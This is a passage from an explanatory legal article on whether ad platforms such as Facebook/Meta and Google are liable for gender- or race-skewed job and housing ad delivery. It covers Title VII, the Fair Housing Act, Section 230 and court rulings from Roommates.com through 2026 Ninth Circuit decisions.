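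Datta and colleagues urged policymakers to consider whether the narrow scope of Section 704(b) is still appropriate, and urged platforms to give advertisers a way to reach diverse audiences where the law requires it. They did not draft an amendment, but Section 804(c) is an obvious model. Removing the list of covered entities from Section 704(b) would put platforms under the same duty for job ads as for housing ads, though it would not settle whether a hidden choice of audience indicates a preference.

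Congress has not taken this up. A copy of the U.S. Code from March 2026 shows only one amendment to Section 704(b), made in 1972 to add joint labor-management committees.

### Charges against Facebook since 2018

Workers have tried to use the existing statute. In 2018 the ACLU, a law firm and the Communications Workers of America filed EEOC charges against Facebook and ten advertisers, including a police department, a tire retailer and an employment agency. The advertisers had targeted their job ads at men. The groups argued that Facebook was also liable because it had built a system that encouraged such targeting, had delivered the ads to men and had acted as a recruiter.

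Facebook settled in March 2019 and agreed to stop letting advertisers target job and housing ads by age or gender, according to Claims Journal. The EEOC's findings later that year concerned employers. Neither the settlement nor the findings established whether Facebook was an employment agency.

The next challenge, over ad delivery, came on December 1, 2022, when Real Women in Trucking, a nonprofit for women truck drivers, filed the charge against Meta that Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi wrote. They had collected more than 75 job ads from Meta's public ad library. Most were open to adults of every gender, but Facebook showed one for truck drivers in North Carolina to an audience that was 94% men and 5% women. Men made up more than 99% of the audience for a fleet mechanic ad in Chicago, but only 2% of the audience for a school administrative assistant ad.

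Meta publishes these breakdowns only for ads it has classified as political or about social issues, so the collection is not a random sample of job ads. The collection still makes the employers' settings an unlikely explanation. Even an employer targeting users interested in trucks would have started with an audience that was 41% women.

Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi mainly argue that Meta is an employment agency because it identifies users who are looking for work, selects those likely to want a particular job, directs them to the employer and sometimes hosts the application form. Facebook had compared itself to a newspaper in an earlier suit. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi reply that Facebook does far more than a newspaper, and that even if the comparison holds, it resembles the newspaper in *Morrow*.

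Meta is more likely to count as an employment agency than Google was in 2014, but it may still fail the test in the EEOC's manual, which depends on an organization's principal function or major activity. A golfers' association met that test because its purposes included finding jobs for members. A bowling congress that appointed tournament directors did not, because the appointments were a sideline. Meta regularly carries job ads, with more than 34,000 active ones on Facebook containing the word "hiring" on one day in November 2022. It is less clear whether job ads are a major activity for a company that sells advertising of every kind.

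The charge also relies on state laws against aiding discrimination and on local laws, such as the District of Columbia's, that treat anyone acting in an employer's interest as an employer. Its remaining theory is that Meta is an employer when it advertises its own job openings. That theory is sound but covers only those ads.

Meta called fairness in ads an industry-wide challenge and said it was working with civil rights groups, academics and regulators to address it, according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022). The charge was still pending in December 2023, when attorneys from the AARP Foundation (2023), which works on behalf of older Americans, joined it.

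## When Section 230 protects an advertising platform

Anyone who publishes a discriminatory housing ad can violate Section 804(c), so an ad platform that carries one will invoke Section 230 as a defense. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after courts had held that services that removed some offensive posts were liable for the ones they missed, which discouraged services from moderating. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026, text on FindLaw), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that Section 230 does not affect some other laws, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law. These exceptions do not include civil rights laws.

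A platform has the defense only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is it an online service? Courts have held that Google's ad system is one, as Datta and colleagues point out.
2. Does the claim treat it as a publisher? Courts look at the duty that the platform allegedly breached. Deciding whether to run, edit or remove other people's material is a publisher's work.
3. Did someone else provide the unlawful information? The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so an advertiser and a platform can both be providers of the same ad.

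Datta and his co-authors argue that choosing an ad's audience is publishing, one of the acts that Section 804(c) forbids. They cite *Mayers v. Ridley* (1972), in which an appeals court applied the housing ban to an official who kept racially restrictive covenants on file where buyers could consult them. But if choosing an audience is publishing, a claim about that choice treats the platform as a publisher. Their case against immunity therefore depends on showing that the platform itself provided part of the unlawful information.

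### Roommates.com and Craigslist

In 2008 two appeals courts applied Section 230 to housing websites and reached opposite results. Roommates.com, which matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one, made every user disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. Users also had to choose from menus the kind of people they would live with, and the site used the answers to decide which listings each user saw. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the unlawful content and could not claim immunity for it.

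Craigslist users wrote their own housing ads, some of which stated illegal preferences. The Seventh Circuit held that Craigslist was immune because nothing in its service induced anyone to express such a preference.

Courts let a service keep its immunity if it only provides a neutral tool, which others may use lawfully or unlawfully. The service loses immunity if it makes a material contribution, which means that it is responsible for what makes the content unlawful. The judges in *Roommates.com* gave an example close to ad targeting. A housing site that let users block emails by their own criteria would stay immune even though some users could use this to exclude people of one race, as long as the site did not require discriminatory criteria.

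### The selection of viewers as part of the ad

In both 2008 cases, the unlawful preference appeared in text on the site. The ads in the Google experiment had neutral wording, such as "$200k+ Jobs", so they could be unlawful only because of who saw them. Datta and his co-authors therefore argue that whoever selects the viewers is responsible for what makes such an ad unlawful. On this view, a platform that selects them without instructions from the advertiser becomes a co-developer of the ad and loses its immunity.

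This argument depends on their earlier claim that a hidden choice of audience can indicate a preference. If that claim is right, the platform has expressed a preference that the advertiser did not supply, and Section 230, which covers information provided by others, is a poor fit. Otherwise, the platform has not violated Section 804(c) and does not need immunity.

A court could still resist this argument by reading "information" narrowly. The advertiser supplied every word and picture in the ad, and a list of the people who saw it is not obviously part of the ad's content. Even Datta and co-authors put "content" in quotation marks when they apply the word to targeting.

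### Four scenarios

Datta and his co-authors apply the argument to four possible causes of a mostly male audience.

| Cause of the skew | Is the platform immune? | The authors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser selects men | Probably | The platform allows advertisers to choose by gender but does not require it, so the menu is a neutral tool |
| The platform's learning system selects men | No | The advertiser has no part in the decision and may not know of it |
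| The advertiser selects keywords | Usually | The advertiser is free to reject any keyword the platform suggests |
| Rivals outbid the advertiser for women | No | Rivals decide what to pay, but the platform decides who sees the ad |

In 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "Ethnic Affinities" such as African American. Datta and co-authors found it troubling that Facebook might escape liability under Section 230 if courts considered that option a neutral tool.

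The protection for keywords comes from cases about search ads, such as *Goddard v. Google* (2009), in which a federal trial court held that Google's keyword suggestions were a neutral tool. Datta and his co-authors would not automatically extend that protection to a platform that uses keywords to decide who sees an ad. The outcome would depend on the keywords and how the system used them.

Even if a platform loses its immunity, a plaintiff must still show that it broke some other law. Roommates.com ultimately won its case because the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate. Google would probably face no federal liability for the coaching ads under any of the four scenarios, since Section 704(b) probably does not apply to it. The authors argue that the same conduct with a housing ad could make Google liable under Section 804(c).

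### Outbidding and mixed causes

The conclusion about outbidding is the least convincing of the four. Datta and his co-authors reason that Google bears the same responsibility as if there had been no bidding, because it makes the final decision about where an ad goes. But Google also makes that decision when an advertiser asks to target men, and they consider it immune in that case.

They could answer that an advertiser who asks for men supplies the unlawful preference, while a clothing store that lawfully bids more for women has expressed no view about who should see a housing ad. Only the auction turns the store's bid into a mostly male audience for the housing ad. This makes the platform the only party that could be responsible, but it does not show that the platform contributed anything discriminatory. Because the distinction between men and women came from the store, and the platform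 ranked every bid by the same formula, a court could reasonably call the auction a neutral tool.

The platform's position is weaker when its own software uses gender to predict clicks, because then the platform makes the distinction itself.

Datta and his co-authors thought the real skew probably came from a combination of advertiser and platform choices, a case that none of the four scenarios settles. For example, a landlord might ask for high earners, and the platform, knowing little about users' incomes, might show the ad mostly to men. Because of the phrase "in whole or in part," the plaintiff need not prove that the platform acted alone. The plaintiff must still prove that the platform's contribution made the ad unlawful, and the landlord and the platform hold the evidence.

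A plaintiff can usually demand that evidence only if the suit survives an early motion to dismiss. In ruling on that motion, judges assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Three later rulings on discriminatory ads come from this stage. They don't cite the 2018 paper or decide what Facebook's systems did.

### Optional menus in *Vargas* and *Liapes*

In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), users sued under fair housing law over menus that let advertisers exclude groups such as women or parents. The trial court had dismissed the case, partly because it found that the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury and so lacked standing. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent in New York City, had searched Facebook's Marketplace for housing while sitting beside a white friend who used the same criteria. The friend received more ads for homes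 in the areas Vargas wanted.

Two of the three judges thought this was enough for standing. They did not require Vargas to identify the ads, because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them from her. Judge Owens dissented. He wrote that only paid ads used the menus and that Vargas did not say whether her friend's extra results were paid, although Facebook labels paid ads "Sponsored". That omission was a real gap in her evidence. Her comparison was like running the AdFisher experiment with only one browser in each group. It may be enough to start a lawsuit, but it could not prove that the menus caused the difference.

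The majority also held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook on the facts alleged. Facebook had created the categories, sorted users into them and given housing advertisers simple menus for excluding people. Facebook argued that advertisers did not have to discriminate. The majority called this a weak distinction at most, since users of Roommates.com could also choose a nondiscriminatory answer, such as "straight or gay". Facebook also argued that it offered the menus to every kind of advertiser, for many lawful purposes. According to the complaint, however, it had promoted its ad tools with success stories from a housing developer and a real estate agency. The majority concluded that a discriminatory tool did not become neutral because Facebook also offered it to other advertisers.

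Under *Vargas*, a platform can lose immunity even when the advertiser chooses whom to exclude. This contradicts the 2018 analysis, under which a platform that offers an optional gender menu probably keeps its immunity.

*Vargas* is an unpublished decision and does not bind later courts. The court also gave little attention to the fact that Roommates.com made every user answer the question, whereas a Facebook advertiser could ignore the exclusion menus. The law professor Eric Goldman, who criticized the ruling, points out in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling* that the *Roommates.com* opinion promised immunity to sites that neither encourage illegal content nor require users to enter it, but denied immunity to sites that contribute materially to the illegality. A site with an optional menu can qualify for immunity under the first test and lose it under the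 second. The law firm Pillsbury complained that *Vargas* had introduced "meaningful ambiguity" into the circuit's law and could discourage innovative uses of algorithms.

The plaintiff had stronger facts in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in a published opinion in September 2023. Samantha Liapes, aged 48, alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex, including one shown only to men aged 30 to 49. She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses from discriminating intentionally. A trial judge dismissed her case, but the Court of Appeal revived it.

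The court relied on *Vargas* when it discussed the menus, so Goldman's objection applies here too. But Liapes also alleged that Facebook encouraged advertisers to use the menus. Facebook's training program suggested that a company with mostly female customers might "reach women and exclude men". A platform that gives such advice does more than offer a neutral tool, even under the narrower test Datta and his co-authors used.

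The court reached the same result on ad delivery that Datta and co-authors had reached for a learning system. Liapes alleged that Facebook's algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had not restricted the audience by either, and the court held that this made Facebook more like a developer of content. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and that any unequal effect was unintended. The court answered that software that expressly uses gender is not neutral on its face, and that the pursuit of profit does not excuse discrimination. That reasoning would be hard to extend to a skew caused only by rival advertisers' bids.

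### Delivery alone in *Equal Rights Center*

*Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a D.C. Superior Court order of July 24, 2025, comes closest to the situation that most concerned Datta and his co-authors, because the claim does not depend on any advertiser's instructions. A civil rights group alleged that Meta's delivery algorithm disproportionately sends for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Princeton researchers had found this pattern even when advertisers used neutral criteria.

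The group sued Meta under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, arguing that Meta had broken that law by violating the District's Human Rights Act. Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case. She reasoned that Section 230 protects a company only from claims over harm that comes from other people's content, and that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering of the ads. She held that Meta was not immune just because its steering depended on advertisers' ads.

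Her reasoning is simpler than the 2018 argument because she did not need to find that Meta had helped to develop the ads or decide whether a hidden choice of audience indicates a preference. Meta wanted her to apply the District's ban on ads that indicate a refusal of service. She held that this ban did not apply because nobody alleged that Meta's ads indicated such a refusal. She let the claim proceed under a provision that guarantees everyone full and equal enjoyment of a service. At this stage, it was also enough to allege that a specific practice had an unequal effect.

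Laws of that type may therefore suit cases about ad delivery better than Section 804(c) does. The Brookings article calls the decision a model for using state law, though its author used to work for the organization leading the case. The decision is one trial judge's order, so other courts need not follow it.

### Rulings that treat algorithmic selection as publishing

Federal appeals courts have mostly protected platforms in suits over what their algorithms recommend. In the Fourth Circuit case *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), the plaintiff's father was a pastor murdered by the white supremacist Dylann Roof in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's design had radicalized Roof. The majority held that Section 230 barred her claims because they attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit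 Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child*, 2025). Judge Rushing partly dissented, writing that a recommendation to join a group is Facebook's own speech (MediaPost, *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*). On October 6, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025).

Taken literally, the majority's phrase covers ad delivery. But a court could follow *M.P.* and still let a woman sue over a housing ad she was never shown, because her complaint would not be about the ad's wording. The daughter's complaint in *M.P.* did depend on what the posts said. According to a passage quoted in Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, she could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of content.

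The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* is a greater threat to the 2018 argument. Two Rohingya women alleged that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts inciting violence against their people in Myanmar. In April 2026 the court held that matching users with content is publishing, even when they have not asked for it. It also held that an algorithm which promotes whatever attracts engagement does not contribute materially to unlawful posts, because it treats all content alike. A platform could make the same argument about a system that only maximizes clicks on ads. Unlike *Vargas*, which the opinion does not mention, the decision is binding in the Ninth Circuit. But the two women did not claim that the software used a viewer's sex or race, so the decision leaves open a case in which a plaintiff can show that it did.

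All three judges in *Doe 1* thought their court's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

Two of the judges, Berzon and Fletcher, preferred the Third Circuit's approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended videos of a self-choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not apply. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a platform's choices about arranging other people's posts as expressive.

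Under *Anderson*, a platform whose system selects the audience for a housing ad would lose immunity even if it did not co-develop the ad. The platform could also gain a new defense, because a company whose selection of viewers is speech can claim First Amendment protection. *Moody* did not settle whether an algorithm that only maximizes engagement expresses anything, as Justice Barrett noted in a separate opinion.

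Congress could change the statute, and *Bad Internet Bills*, a Fight for the Future campaign page against such proposals, lists efforts to end Section 230 among the measures before Congress. The more immediate change came from the Ninth Circuit, which let some 2,400 suits over social media addiction proceed on August 10, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The judges held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid trial, so a company that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case has no right to appeal immediately.

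The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can establish the defense (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The delay helps plaintiffs in ad cases because they may obtain the advertiser's instructions, the rivals' bids and the platform's predictions before an appeals court rules on immunity. Datta and his co-authors had none of that evidence.
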